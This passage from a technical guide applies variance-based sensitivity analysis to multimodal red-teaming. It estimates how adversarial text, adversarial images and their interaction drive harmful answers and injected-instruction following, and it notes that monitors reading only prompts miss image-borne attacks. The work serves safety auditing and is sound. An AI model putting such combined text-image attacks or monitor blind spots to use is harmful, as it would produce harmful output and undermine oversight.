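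A large interaction share for a rare failure is therefore weak evidence that the model combines the text and image in a special way. An additive mechanism with a high threshold could equally produce the 1% row of the table. To tell the two apart, a tester would need scores below the threshold, such as the probability that the model begins a harmful answer on pairs where it still refuses.

Variance alone is also a less suitable measure when failures are rare. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues point out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis* that Sobol indices measure fluctuations around the mean and become less appropriate for studying the tail. Attackers look for those rare failures, so a report should include the failure rates of the worst pairs alongside the variance shares.

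### Probability or log-odds

The worked example in the previous section, with harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80, had an interaction share of 18%. The log-odds of a probability $P$ are $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above. Converting each cell gives

| Log-odds of harm | Plain image | Adversarial image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | −3.89 | −1.39 | −2.64 |
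| Adversarial text | −2.20 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| Average | −3.04 | 0.00 | −1.52 |

The text part is now 1.12 in size, the image part 1.52 and the interaction 0.27. Squaring these gives variances of 1.25, 2.32 and 0.07, so the text accounts for 34% of the total variance, the image for 64% and the interaction for 2%.

Adversarial text multiplies the odds of harm by 5.4 when the image is plain and by 16 when it is adversarial. If the factor had been 5.4 both times, the probability of harm when both are adversarial would have been 58% instead of 80%. The 2% share therefore corresponds to a probability of harm 22 percentage points higher in the worst cell, and it would be wrong to dismiss it.

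A different scale could remove this interaction entirely. Making either the text or the image adversarial raises the risk, whichever version of the other input accompanies it. In a two-by-two table like that, some change of scale that keeps the four values in order will make the effects add exactly. Statisticians call such an interaction removable. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* traces this to the theory of measurement and contrasts it with a crossing interaction, in which one input reverses the direction of the other's effect. No order-preserving change of scale can remove a crossing interaction. The dog and cat questions show one, since changing the photo raises the chance of a yes for one question and lowers it for the other.

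Model C is on the boundary. Its failure rate is the same in three cells and higher in the fourth, so the split into thirds is the same on any scale that keeps equal rates equal and different rates different. The interaction therefore remains after a change of scale when harm strictly requires both inputs, but it may disappear when harm merely exceeds the sum of two separate effects. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because a few dozen runs per cell can't distinguish a failure rate of zero from one of 0.1%.

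Changing the scale can even reverse the sign. In the following example, adversarial text multiplies the odds of harm by 9 and an adversarial image also multiplies them by 9. The log-odds have no interaction at any baseline. The probabilities do:

| Harm with both plain | One adversarial | Both adversarial | Second difference | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 45% | +0.29 | 18% |
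| 10% | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 90% | 98.8% | −0.31 | 17% |

Two inputs can seem especially dangerous together in a well-defended model and redundant in a poorly defended one, even though they multiply the odds by the same factors in both. This happens because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities gets steeper up to 50% and flatter afterwards. Sadowski, Dahl and colleagues (2026) analyse the same problem in *The geometry of G × E*, which concerns how genes and environments jointly affect health. They prove that if two effects add on one scale and an order-preserving transformation bends the same way throughout, the direction of the bend and the signs of the two main effects determine the sign of the resulting interaction. This rule doesn't apply to the log-odds curve, which bends both ways. In their example, two genetic variants that both raise a trait have interactions of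 opposite sign after the trait is converted to risk.

Sadowski and colleagues argue that an analyst should choose the scale that makes the results meaningful for the purpose at hand, and that being able to remove an interaction by changing scale is no reason to do so. For a safety audit, this favours the probability scale. A rise from 20% to 80% means four times as many harmful answers, even if the effects multiply exactly on the odds scale.

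The argument for log-odds is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so an attack that triples a low risk can't triple a risk of 80%. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* addresses the similar question of whether two drugs do more together than their separate effects predict. It recommends using log-odds by default for outcomes between 0 and 1, and reporting results on at least two scales when the right one is uncertain.

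Experiments suggest that log-odds and probabilities suit different kinds of interaction. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared the two scales on language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. When probabilities were near 0 or 1, log-odds more reliably recovered "or" interactions planted in the inputs, in which either of two cues is enough for an answer. Removing one of those cues might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the change is harder to see in the probability. Log-odds did worse than probabilities on planted "and" interactions, which need both cues. Harm that needs both text and image is an "and" interaction. The experiments used a different interaction measure, based on Shapley values, so they are only indirect evidence about Sobol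 shares.

Another problem with log-odds is that they are minus infinity when a cell has no failures. The usual remedy is to replace zero with a small number, such as Delaunay's 0.0001. Suppose the 0.02 in the worked example came from one failure in 50 runs, and a repeat produced none. On the probability scale, the second difference moves from 0.52 to 0.50. On the log-odds scale with Delaunay's value, it moves from +1.08 to −4.24, and the interaction share goes from 2% to 7%. Replacing zero with 0.01 instead would give a second difference of +0.37, so the sign of the interaction depends on one run and an arbitrary constant.

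Published success rates usually pool many prompts, which further complicates the decomposition. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which half the cases have log-odds of 0 and half have log-odds of 4. The average log-odds are 2, but the log-odds of the average probability are 1.05. This gap is likely to matter for jailbreaks, since prompts vary widely in how well they work. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fits a log-odds model to jailbreak attempts and estimates a standard deviation of 1.92 between prompts, so a difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by almost 7. A log-odds decomposition of pooled rates may therefore differ from the average of the decompositions for individual prompts.

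Testers with access to a model's internals have a third option, which is to decompose the logits, as Hessel and Lee did with EMAP. When there are only two possible answers, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds. A single logit can have an interaction that doesn't affect the output, because adding the same amount to every answer's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that amount can vary with the text-image pair. Decomposing the log-odds of the chosen answer against all others avoids this problem. For long answers labelled by a judge, no single logit corresponds to the outcome, so testers choose between probabilities and log-odds estimated from repeated runs.

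### Restoring the sign

The images discussed so far make a model do harm, but an image can also make it refuse. Suppose Model E answers a harmful typed request 40% of the time when the photo is ordinary, but never when the photo contains something its safety training taught it to avoid, such as a weapon. Models C and D from earlier are included for comparison, and "suspect" means any input that might change the failure rate.

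| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, plain image | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suspect text, plain image | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Plain text, suspect image | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Suspect text, suspect image | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Interaction share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second difference | +0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Average change due to suspect image | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |

Models C, D and E have the same text, image and interaction shares, so a tester who saw only the shares would give the same verdict on a photo that unlocks harm and a photo that prevents it. The second difference separates C from D and E. Separating D from E also requires the direction of the image's main effect, because a negative second difference can mean either that the two inputs are redundant or that one cancels the other.

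In symbols, the second difference between a baseline pair $(t_0,v_0)$ and a changed pair $(t_1,v_1)$ is

$$\Delta = f(t_1,v_1)-f(t_1,v_0)-f(t_0,v_1)+f(t_0,v_0).$$

The mean and both main effects cancel, so $\Delta$ depends only on the interaction part. In a two-by-two table with equal weights, it is four times the interaction part of the doubly changed cell. That is why 0.13 in the worked example became 0.52. For larger sets of texts and images, drawing both texts and both images independently from the test mix gives

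$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]=4\,\mathrm{Var}(f_{TV}).$$

The interaction share is the average squared second difference divided by four times the total variance, and squaring removes the sign of each difference.

Averaging the unsquared differences over all such draws would not recover the sign, because swapping $t_0$ and $t_1$ reverses the sign of $\Delta$ and the average is zero. The sign is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated baseline input, such as a blank image or a neutral prompt. Even with a fixed baseline, one image may make the model comply with a request while another makes it refuse, and an average over images would hide both effects. It is better to list the largest second differences in each direction, with the pairs that produced them.

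The list can also help check whether the scale is creating the interaction. Sadowski and colleagues suggest checking whether the interactions consistently have the sign their rule predicts from the main effects. If they do, a change of scale may account for them, but if the signs are mixed, no transformation that bends in one direction can explain them all. For failure probabilities derived from log-odds, this check makes sense only when all the rates are below 50% or all are above it.

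### Matching failures to parts

The following table assumes two texts, two images, equal weights and the probability scale. The baseline is the plain or clean pair, and the patterns are idealised.

| What happens | Outcome score | Parts that show it | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction wins whatever the user asks | Followed the image's instruction | Image only | Zero |
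| An injected instruction wins unless the prompt warns against it | Followed the image's instruction | All three | Negative, because the warning cancels the image's effect |
| A harmful typed request succeeds with any image | Gave a harmful answer | Text only | Zero |
| A photo unlocks a request that the model otherwise refuses, or a harmless photo and question combine into harm | Gave a harmful answer | All three, and mostly interaction if both inputs are rare | Positive |
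| Either input is enough for harm | Gave a harmful answer | All three | Negative, with both main effects upwards |
| A photo makes the model refuse a request it would have answered | Gave a harmful answer | All three | Negative, with the image's main effect downwards |
| The model correctly answers yes to different questions about different photos | Said yes | Interaction only | Positive or negative, depending on the baseline |

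An interaction share is interpretable only if the tester also reports the outcome score, its scale, the weights of the inputs, the other two shares and the signed second differences with their baseline. For the worked example, the report might read: "We measured the probability of a harmful answer for two texts and two images, weighted equally. The shares were 31% for text, 51% for image and 18% for interaction, and the second difference from the plain pair was +0.52. In log-odds, the shares were 34%, 64% and 2%, and the second difference was +1.08." The report should also include the four failure rates so that readers can recompute the shares with different input weights.

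## What it costs to estimate the interaction share

The interaction share is an average over every pairing of a set of prompts with a set of images, so estimating it can take many model calls. EMAP runs all the pairs. For 500 prompts and 500 images, that is 250,000 calls, or almost three days at one call per second. Sampling some of the pairs takes fewer calls, but if each call returns only a yes or a no, the usual formulas count the randomness of the answers as interaction.

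### Running every pair

The number of calls for a full grid grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a smaller grid needs far fewer. Thirty texts and 30 images need only 900.

A grid drawn at random from a larger pool understates the pool's interaction, because the row and column averages absorb some of it. With $N$ texts and $N$ images, the grid's interaction variance is on average a fraction $(1-1/N)^2$ of the pool's, which is 99.6% for $N=500$, 93% for $N=30$ and 25% for $N=2$. Dividing the estimated variance by this fraction corrects it.

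### Pick-freeze sampling

The standard way to estimate Sobol indices without a full grid is pick-freeze sampling, which Sáo, Roustant and Maciel (2024), in *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions*, describe for any group of inputs. With text as one group and image as the other, the steps are:

1. Draw a prompt $t$ and an image $v$, then independently draw another prompt $t'$ and another image $v'$.
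2. Run the model on $(t,v)$ and call the score $Y$.
3. Keep ("freeze") the text and run the model on $(t,v')$, giving $Y^*$.
4. Keep the image and run the model on $(t',v)$, giving $Y^\circ$.
5. Repeat all of this $N$ times, for a total of $3N$ calls.

$Y$ and $Y^*$ share only the prompt. For a given prompt they are independent and each averages $\mu+f_T(t)$, so over all prompts their product averages $\mu^2+\mathrm{Var}(f_T)$. Their covariance is therefore the variance of the text's main effect. In the worked example, with harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80, the product averages 0.1073. Subtracting $0.28^2=0.0784$ leaves 0.0289, as before.

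The Janon-Monod formula turns this covariance into a first-order index:

$$\hat S_T=\frac{\frac1N\sum_k Y_kY_k^*-m^2}{\frac1N\sum_k\frac{Y_k^2+(Y_k^*)^2}{2}-m^2},\qquad m=\frac1N\sum_k\frac{Y_k+Y_k^*}{2}.$$

The estimator pools both sets of runs to estimate the mean and variance, which makes it more precise than it would be with one set. Its numerator is slightly too low on average, and Owen gives a correction that needs no extra calls.

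For the total index, Sáo and colleagues recommend Jansen's formula. It keeps the image and measures how much the score changes when the text changes:

$$\hat S_T^{\mathrm{tot}}=\frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_k (Y_k-Y_k^\circ)^2}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(Y)}.$$

Subtracting $\hat S_T$ from this gives an estimate of the interaction share. In the worked example, Jansen's numerator averages 0.0458, and subtracting 0.0289 leaves the correct interaction variance of 0.0169.

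Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2018) prove in *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method* that the errors of first-order estimates like this one become normally distributed as $N$ grows and shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many calls. Their result also covers several indices estimated from the same runs, whose errors are correlated. A tester needs this joint result to put a confidence interval on the difference between two indices.

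Treating text and image as two groups takes fewer calls than separating topic, wording, font size and other factors. According to Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, estimating all the first-order and total indices for $d$ separate factors takes $N(d+2)$ calls. In an example from Gamboa and colleagues, 99 inputs and a budget of 1,000 calls leave a sample of only ten for each first-order index.

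Estimating interactions between individual factors takes even more calls. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) gives this large number of pairs as the reason analysts seldom go beyond first-order terms. Owen describes a design that estimates all pairwise interactions with $N(2d+2)$ calls, so ten factors need $22N$ calls instead of $12N$. *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels* (da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues, 2023) points to designs that rearrange the same input values and need only $2N$ calls for all first-order and pairwise indices, though total indices still require more calls with every added factor.

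### Four calls at a time

With two groups, the $N(d+2)$ design makes four calls per draw instead of three because it also runs $(t',v')$. The fourth call lets us compute a second difference, $\Delta$, which contains only the interaction terms of the four pairs. Squaring $\Delta$ gives four squared terms, which each average $\mathrm{Var}(f_{TV})$, and cross-products, which average to zero. The cross-products average to zero because any two of the interaction terms differ in their text, their image or both, and the interaction averages to zero over either input. The average of $\Delta^2/4$ over many quadruples therefore estimates the interaction variance.

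Owen gives the general version, which divides by $2^k$ for a group of $k$ inputs. The estimate is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is exactly zero when there is no interaction.

The four-call estimator can need far fewer calls overall than subtracting the two pick-freeze estimates. Suppose a large pool of prompts and images is half plain and half adversarial, and they all behave like the worked example. If the tester can read the probability of harm directly, the four-call estimator takes about 34 quadruples, or 137 calls, to estimate the interaction variance with a standard error of 0.005. The subtraction takes about 1,840 calls for the same precision, because its main effects cancel only on average, while the four-call estimator cancels them within every quadruple.

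Owen also has a three-call estimator, the average of

$$\big(f(t,v)-f(t',v)\big)\big(f(t,v)-f(t,v')\big).$$

It is correct on average, but in this example it needs about 1,400 calls.

The interaction share is the interaction variance divided by the total variance. The tester can estimate the total variance from the same runs, as half the average squared difference between $f(t,v)$ and $f(t',v')$.

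### When each call returns a yes or a no

Usually each call gives the tester only a label of 1 or 0. If the probability of harm is $p$, the label has variance $p(1-p)$ even when the text and image stay the same. All four labels in a quadruple add their own variance to the squared second difference, so

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb E[\hat\Delta^2]=\mathrm{Var}(f_{TV})+\mathbb E[p(1-p)].$$

In the worked example, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0196, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.16 for the four conditions, with an average of 0.107. The estimate therefore converges to 0.124 instead of 0.0169, more than seven times the correct value, and drawing more quadruples doesn't reduce this error.

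Pick-freeze has the same problem. Its covariances are still correct because separate runs have independent randomness, but the variance in the denominator rises from 0.094 to 0.202. The text share falls from 31% to 14% and the image share from 51% to 24%. The remaining 62% looks like interaction, although the true share is 18%. A model that fails at random 30% of the time, whatever the input, would get an interaction share of 100%. Owen notes that in classical experiments the highest-order term typically contains the measurement error. With only two groups, that term is the interaction.

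The repair is to run each of the four pairs twice, compute a second difference from each set of runs, and average the product:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(f_{TV})=\frac{1}{4n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\hat\Delta_{k,1}\hat\Delta_{k,2}.$$

The two sets of errors are independent, so their product averages to zero and the inflation disappears. Individual products can be negative, and the tester should keep them because dropping them would bias the estimate upwards again.

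To work out the budget, let $s^2$ be the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the four pairs in a quadruple. The variance of one product is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\Delta^2+s^2)^2\big]-\big(\mathbb E[\Delta^2]\big)^2.$$

For the pool described above, this is $0.2868-0.0046=0.2822$. Dividing by $4^2$ gives 0.01764 for each quadruple. A standard error of 0.005 then requires $0.01764/0.005^2\approx 706$ quadruples, or about 5,600 calls. The tester would learn that the interaction share is about 18%, give or take 5 percentage points, before allowing for error in the total variance. With access to probabilities, the same precision takes 137 calls, about one-fortieth as many.

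A grid can do better than random quadruples because each answer contributes to many second differences. The tester runs the whole grid twice, computes the interaction part of each cell from each run, and averages the products of the two values. With the correction for grid size, a 30-by-30 grid reaches a standard error just under 0.005 with 1,800 calls. But it contains only 30 prompts, whereas 706 quadruples use about 1,400, so the grid loses some of its advantage if prompts vary much more than in this example. When only two particular texts and two particular images matter, about 75 runs of each of the four pairs are enough, or 300 calls in total.

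Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, correct the indices instead. They treat the noise as an extra input and measure its total index, $T_\varepsilon$, by rerunning the model with everything else fixed. The corrected indices are

$$S_T=\frac{S_T^{\text{noisy}}}{1-T_\varepsilon},\qquad S_T^{\mathrm{tot}}=\frac{S_T^{\mathrm{tot},\,\text{noisy}}-T_\varepsilon}{1-T_\varepsilon}.$$

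For yes/no labels, half the rate at which two runs of the same pair disagree is an estimate of the average of $p(1-p)$. In the worked example, $T_\varepsilon$ is 53%, and the formulas correct the text's first-order index from 14% to 31% and its total index from 76% to 49%. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko derive the formulas for noise that does not depend on the inputs. Label noise does depend on the inputs, but the formulas still hold here because the labels for each pair average to $p$. Dividing by $1-T_\varepsilon$ magnifies the sampling error, and in Kotlyarov and Prikhodko's experiments the corrected estimates were less biased but more variable.

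### More inputs or more repeats

Many testers run each pair several times and treat the average as the probability. With $m$ repeats the noise falls to $0.107/m$, but this can still distort the result. In the worked example, the share left over after subtracting the main effects would be:

| Runs of each pair | Apparent interaction share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 100 | 19% |
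| No noise | 18% |

Kouye and Mazo (2024), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators*, study how to divide a fixed budget between new inputs and repeats. If the number of repeats stays constant, the bias remains however large the budget becomes. Too many repeats leave too few different inputs, which makes the estimate imprecise. For a budget of $T$ runs, the paper recommends

$$m=(2\rho^2)^{1/3}\,T^{1/3},$$

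where $\rho$ is the average noise variance. In simulations with up to ten million runs, this rule did better than always using five repeats and better than using $\sqrt T$ repeats.

With $\rho=0.107$ and $T=10{,}000$, the rule gives about six repeats. To estimate $\rho$, the algorithm runs a few inputs twice and averages the squared differences. That average is twice the noise variance, so it must be halved. The published formula omits the factor of one half, and following it literally would give about ten repeats.

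The rule comes from an analysis of first-order indices and is less suitable for finding the interaction by subtraction. Six repeats would still produce an apparent interaction share of 31%. Multiplying independent second differences is a better way to remove the bias, and any further repeats can then be used to improve precision. For example, averaging four runs in each half of the product reduces the number of calls from 5,600 to about 3,300. This works because the prompts of each type behave identically in the example. The more prompts differ, the more useful it is to use calls for new ones.

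Averaging over repeats also affects what the indices measure. *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models* (Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud, 2016) gives an example in which one input sets the average output and another sets how much the output varies. If we average over the randomness before computing the indices, the second input appears to have no influence. Averaging loses little for yes/no labels, because the probability of failure also determines how much the label varies. But if a judge grades harm from 0 to 10, an image that makes the answers swing between very safe and very harmful could leave the average unchanged. A tester who cares about such an image can instead decompose the probability that the grade exceeds some threshold.

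### Errors made by the judge

Repeats reduce the effect of a judge's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a fraction $a$ of harmless answers and misses a fraction $b$ of harmful ones, at the same rates for every text and image. The measured probability is then $a+(1-a-b)p$. All three variances shrink by the same factor, $(1-a-b)^2$, so the shares stay the same once the noise is removed. But the second difference also shrinks, from 0.52 to 0.42 when $a=b=0.1$.

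The shares change if the judge's error rate depends on the pair of inputs. If the judge misses a quarter of harmful answers only when both inputs are adversarial, the measured rate for that condition is 60% instead of 80%. The interaction share then falls from 18% to 13%, and the second difference from 0.52 to 0.32. More calls would make these figures more precise but would not correct them. A tester can check for this problem by having people label a sample of answers from each condition. The judge also adds to the cost, because each of the 5,600 answers needs a judgement.

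### Quasi-random sampling and surrogate models

Quasi-random sampling replaces independent draws with points that cover the input space more evenly. Owen notes that it is generally most effective for functions dominated by low-order effects, so it may help least when the interaction is large. It also needs inputs with meaningful coordinates, such as font size or brightness. A list of prompts lacks these because its numbering is arbitrary, so the nearest equivalent is to use every prompt equally often. Neither approach reduces the randomness of the model's answers.

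With numerical inputs, a tester can also fit a surrogate, a simple formula that approximates the model and takes almost no compute to evaluate. Polynomial chaos uses a sum of polynomials that are orthogonal under the chosen distribution of inputs. To get the Sobol index for a set of inputs, the tester sums the squared coefficients of the terms that contain that set and divides by the sum for all the non-constant terms. Estimating interactions therefore requires no further model calls once the surrogate is fitted.

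Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, fitted polynomial chaos surrogates to two image classifiers, using log-odds as the outcome score. For a classifier of welding defects, they made 1,000 versions of one image by varying its brightness, rotation and tilt. Tilt alone accounted for 37% of the variance, and all the interactions together for 35%. For a classifier that checks car emblems at BMW, they took 100 photographs under different lighting and rotation. Brightness accounted for 23% of the variance, rotation for 37% and their interaction for 40%. So 100 runs were enough to fit a surrogate that included an interaction, but both inputs were image properties and neither classifier took text.

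The same method could estimate how font size interacts with, for example, the strength of a warning in the prompt, but it takes much more computation with many inputs. A polynomial of degree four has 35 coefficients for three inputs and 10,626 for 20. Hart and colleagues add that there is little theory on how closely a surrogate's indices match those of the original model. Their surrogates were additive, which suited their study of first-order indices, but an additive surrogate can't be used here because its interaction share is always zero.

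### Estimates from existing data

Given-data methods use records of past runs, which a tester may already have, and don't require any particular arrangement of inputs. The simplest version sorts the runs into bins by the value of an input and compares the variance within bins with the total variance. Portone and colleagues adapted this method to neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs, but only for first-order indices, because total indices need far more samples. They also found that the usual equally filled bins can cause substantial bias even in large samples. *Simple binning algorithm and SimDec visualization for comprehensive sensitivity analysis* (2023) extends binning to pairs of inputs. In its illustration, four bins for one input become a two-by-two grid for a pair, so each input is divided more coarsely.

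Gamboa and colleagues' rank-based method sorts the runs by one input and multiplies each output by the next in the list. Neighbouring runs have nearly the same value of that input, so the product approximates pick-freeze without new model calls. One sample gives all the first-order indices, but the inputs must be numbers, and the method doesn't estimate interactions.

*Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses nearest neighbours instead, so each input can have several dimensions. It also measures interactions, by estimating the index of two inputs together and subtracting their separate indices. For an input with one or two dimensions, the error falls at roughly $1/\sqrt n$. With $d\ge3$ dimensions, the guaranteed rate is only about $n^{-1/d}$, so at ten dimensions halving the error could take about 1,000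 times as much data. Numerical representations of prompts and images often have hundreds of dimensions.

The kernel method of da Veiga and colleagues keeps the faster rate for indices of any order if the output varies smoothly enough with the inputs. The required smoothness increases with the number of dimensions. Smoothness is a doubtful assumption for prompts, since changing one word can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

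With two groups, a first-order method can estimate the interaction share by subtracting the other two shares from 1, because the three add up to 1. But the remainder then includes the noise, as it does in pick-freeze. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this by estimating the joint index from the data. In the worked example with yes/no labels, the joint index is 47% and the interaction index is 8.4%, and dividing the interaction index by the joint index gives the 18%. These calculations all assume that text and image are independent, which is rarely true of records from ordinary use.

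### Choosing an estimator

The call counts below are for a standard error of about 0.005 in the worked example, except in the last two rows.

| What the tester has | Suitable estimator | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts and two images of particular interest, yes/no answers | Full grid, about 75 runs of each pair | 300 |
| A large pool and access to probabilities | Squared second differences | 137 |
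| A large pool of similar prompts and images, yes/no answers | 30-by-30 grid, run twice | 1,800 |
| A large and varied pool, yes/no answers | Products of repeated second differences | 3,300 to 5,600, and more if prompts of the same type differ |
| A few numerical settings | Polynomial surrogate with interaction terms | 100 to 1,000 in Bahr and colleagues' tests |
| Existing records only | Nearest neighbours, if the inputs have very few dimensions | None |

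Random sampling is impractical for rare failures with any estimator. If harm requires a feature found in 1% of prompts and another found in 1% of images, only about one quadruple in 2,550 has a nonzero second difference. Finding one takes about 10,000 calls on average, even with exact probabilities. The tester can use far fewer calls by drawing half the prompts and half the images from lists of suspected cases, estimating the failure rate for each combination of suspected and ordinary inputs, and then recalculating the shares for the 1% mix.

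## When text and image are correlated

In ordinary use, prompts and images are rarely independent, because people ask about the image they are sending. A question about a ribbon usually comes with a picture of a ribbon. Attackers also match their prompts and images to each other. An application can add another correlation, for example by inserting a warning into the prompt whenever it detects text in the image.

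Correlation between text and image can make one input appear to cause failures that the other causes. Model A from the first section ignores the image and fails only when the text is suspect, 40% of the time. Suppose half the texts and half the images in its traffic are suspect, and 90% of messages match, meaning that both inputs are suspect or both are plain. Messages with suspect images then fail 36% of the time, while messages with plain images fail 4% of the time.

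### What the usual formulas give

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables*, discuss the function $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The function only adds its inputs, so it has no interaction.

When the inputs are correlated, holding $x_1$ fixed to find its main effect also shifts the average of $x_2$, from 0 to $\rho x_1$. The main effect of $x_1$ therefore comes out as $(1+\rho)x_1$, and that of $x_2$ as $(1+\rho)x_2$. Together they overshoot $f$, so the interaction has to remove the excess:

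$$f = (1+\rho)x_1 + (1+\rho)x_2 - \rho(x_1+x_2).$$

To get the indices, divide each part's covariance with $f$ by the variance of $f$. For independent inputs this gives the ordinary Sobol indices, but here it gives

$$S_1 = S_2 = \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad S_{12} = -\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, the indices are 80%, 80% and −60%. They still add up to 100%, but a negative number can't be a share of the variance.

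A negative correlation is more misleading because the result looks plausible. With $\rho = -0.6$, the same formulas attribute 20% of the variance to text, 20% to the image and 60% to their interaction, even though the function only adds the two inputs. An application that attaches warnings to risky images could produce such a correlation.

The earlier example, with harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80, shows how large the distortion can be. When all four pairs were equally common, the shares were 31% for text, 51% for image and 18% for interaction. If 90% of messages match, as in Model A's traffic, the correlation between the two inputs is 0.8, and the usual formulas give 84% for text, 88% for image and −72% for interaction.

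Hart and Gremaud show that the total index keeps its meaning when inputs are correlated. The image's total index is still the share of variance that remains after the best prediction from the text alone. In the example, it is 16% for the image and 12% for the text. Both are low because each input is a good proxy for the other. A monitor that read only the prompts could therefore predict most of the variation in this traffic, but it would do worse if attackers began to pair adversarial images with ordinary text.

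### Empty cells

Suppose adversarial images come only with adversarial texts, and plain images only with plain texts. Two cells of the two-by-two table are then empty. Models A, B, C and D from earlier would all produce the same records, with no failures when both inputs are plain and 40% failures when both are adversarial. No estimator can distinguish these models from any number of such records. In the worked example, the second difference would be 0.82 minus two unknown probabilities, so it could be anywhere from −1.18 to +0.82.

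Even one empty cell is enough to hide the interaction. Suppose adversarial text sometimes comes with a plain image, but an adversarial image never comes with plain text. The records show harm rates of 0.02 when both are plain, 0.10 when only the text is adversarial, and 0.80 when both are adversarial. An additive function, which has no interaction, fits all three rates exactly if the missing rate is 0.72. The true rate is 0.20, but the records don't rule out 0.72.

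Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) analyse both patterns in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. When two yes/no inputs are always equal, they point out that crediting one instead of the other is arbitrary. When only three of the four cells occur, they prefer the decomposition without an interaction because it is the simplest. That is reasonable for summarising data, but in the example it amounts to guessing that the missing rate is 0.72.

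The algorithm goes through the inputs in a fixed order and skips any that add nothing new. In one test, the third input always equalled the second, so it received no credit even though the formula being explained used it. Likewise, if a tester listed text before images, an image category that always came with the same text category would get no credit.

Real records lack many of the possible combinations of prompt and image. A thousand messages, each with its own prompt and photo, fill only 1,000 of a million possible cells. Because each photo appears only once, a function of the photo alone can reproduce every score. To separate the effects of text and image, a tester must first sort the prompts and images into categories that appear together in different combinations.

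Rare cells also make the estimate of the second difference less precise. Suppose each of the two mismatched combinations in the worked example makes up 0.1% of 10,000 records. With only ten records of each, the standard error of the second difference is about 0.16. The 300 designed runs in the previous section give a standard error of about 0.08.

### Running every pair

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation by choosing prompts and images independently. Factorial designs, EMAP, and the pick-freeze and second-difference estimators all do this by pairing each prompt with images drawn separately. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, the average of $x_2$ is then 0 for every value of $x_1$, so the false interaction disappears.

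Marginal averaging uses every image in the pool, while conditional averaging uses only the images that came with a given prompt. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) summarises the debate between the two. Janzing and colleagues showed that marginal averaging gives the causal effects of the inputs under fairly mild assumptions. Conditional averaging can attribute an effect to an input that the model doesn't use, as happened with Model A's images. Hooker and colleagues objected that marginal averaging relies on combinations of inputs with almost no real data, where a model may extrapolate badly.

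This objection is strongest when someone uses a model to learn about the world, for example to find out what drives house prices, because the model's predictions for unfamiliar combinations may be wrong. A safety audit studies the model itself. An attacker can send a text-image pair that no ordinary user would, and a harmful answer matters even if the pair is unusual.

Mismatched pairs can still make the results less informative. If someone asks "How much of this can he have?" about a photo of a tax form, the model has no harmful portion size to give. Suppose 50 questions are each paired with all 50 photos in a set, and each question gets a harmful answer only with its own photo. Every question and every photo then has the same failure rate, 1 in 50, so the main effects are zero and the interaction share is 100%. That share is correct, but it may show little more than that each question refers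 to its own photo.

One solution is to sort the inputs by topic and run every text-image pair within each topic, for example by combining questions about feeding pets with photos of pets and food. Another is to use prompts that make sense with any picture.

If the tester also knows how often each text-image pair occurs in use, they can compute the decompositions described below by reweighting the measured failure rates, without running the model again.

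### A decomposition for correlated inputs

Another remedy keeps the correlation and changes the definition of the parts. The two main effects may be correlated with each other, but the interaction must be uncorrelated with every function of the text alone and every function of the image alone, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. Charles Stone (1994) and Giles Hooker (2007) developed this approach. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, extended it to more distributions and used it to define new sensitivity indices.

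With two inputs, the mean and main effects add up to the best additive approximation of the score, with each pair of input values weighted by how often it occurs. The interaction is the remainder. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, the additive approximation is exact, so the interaction is zero for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1.

The variance now includes a covariance term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}(f_T) + \mathrm{Var}(f_V) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_T,f_V) + \mathrm{Var}(f_{TV}).$$

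Chastaing and colleagues add one covariance to each main effect:

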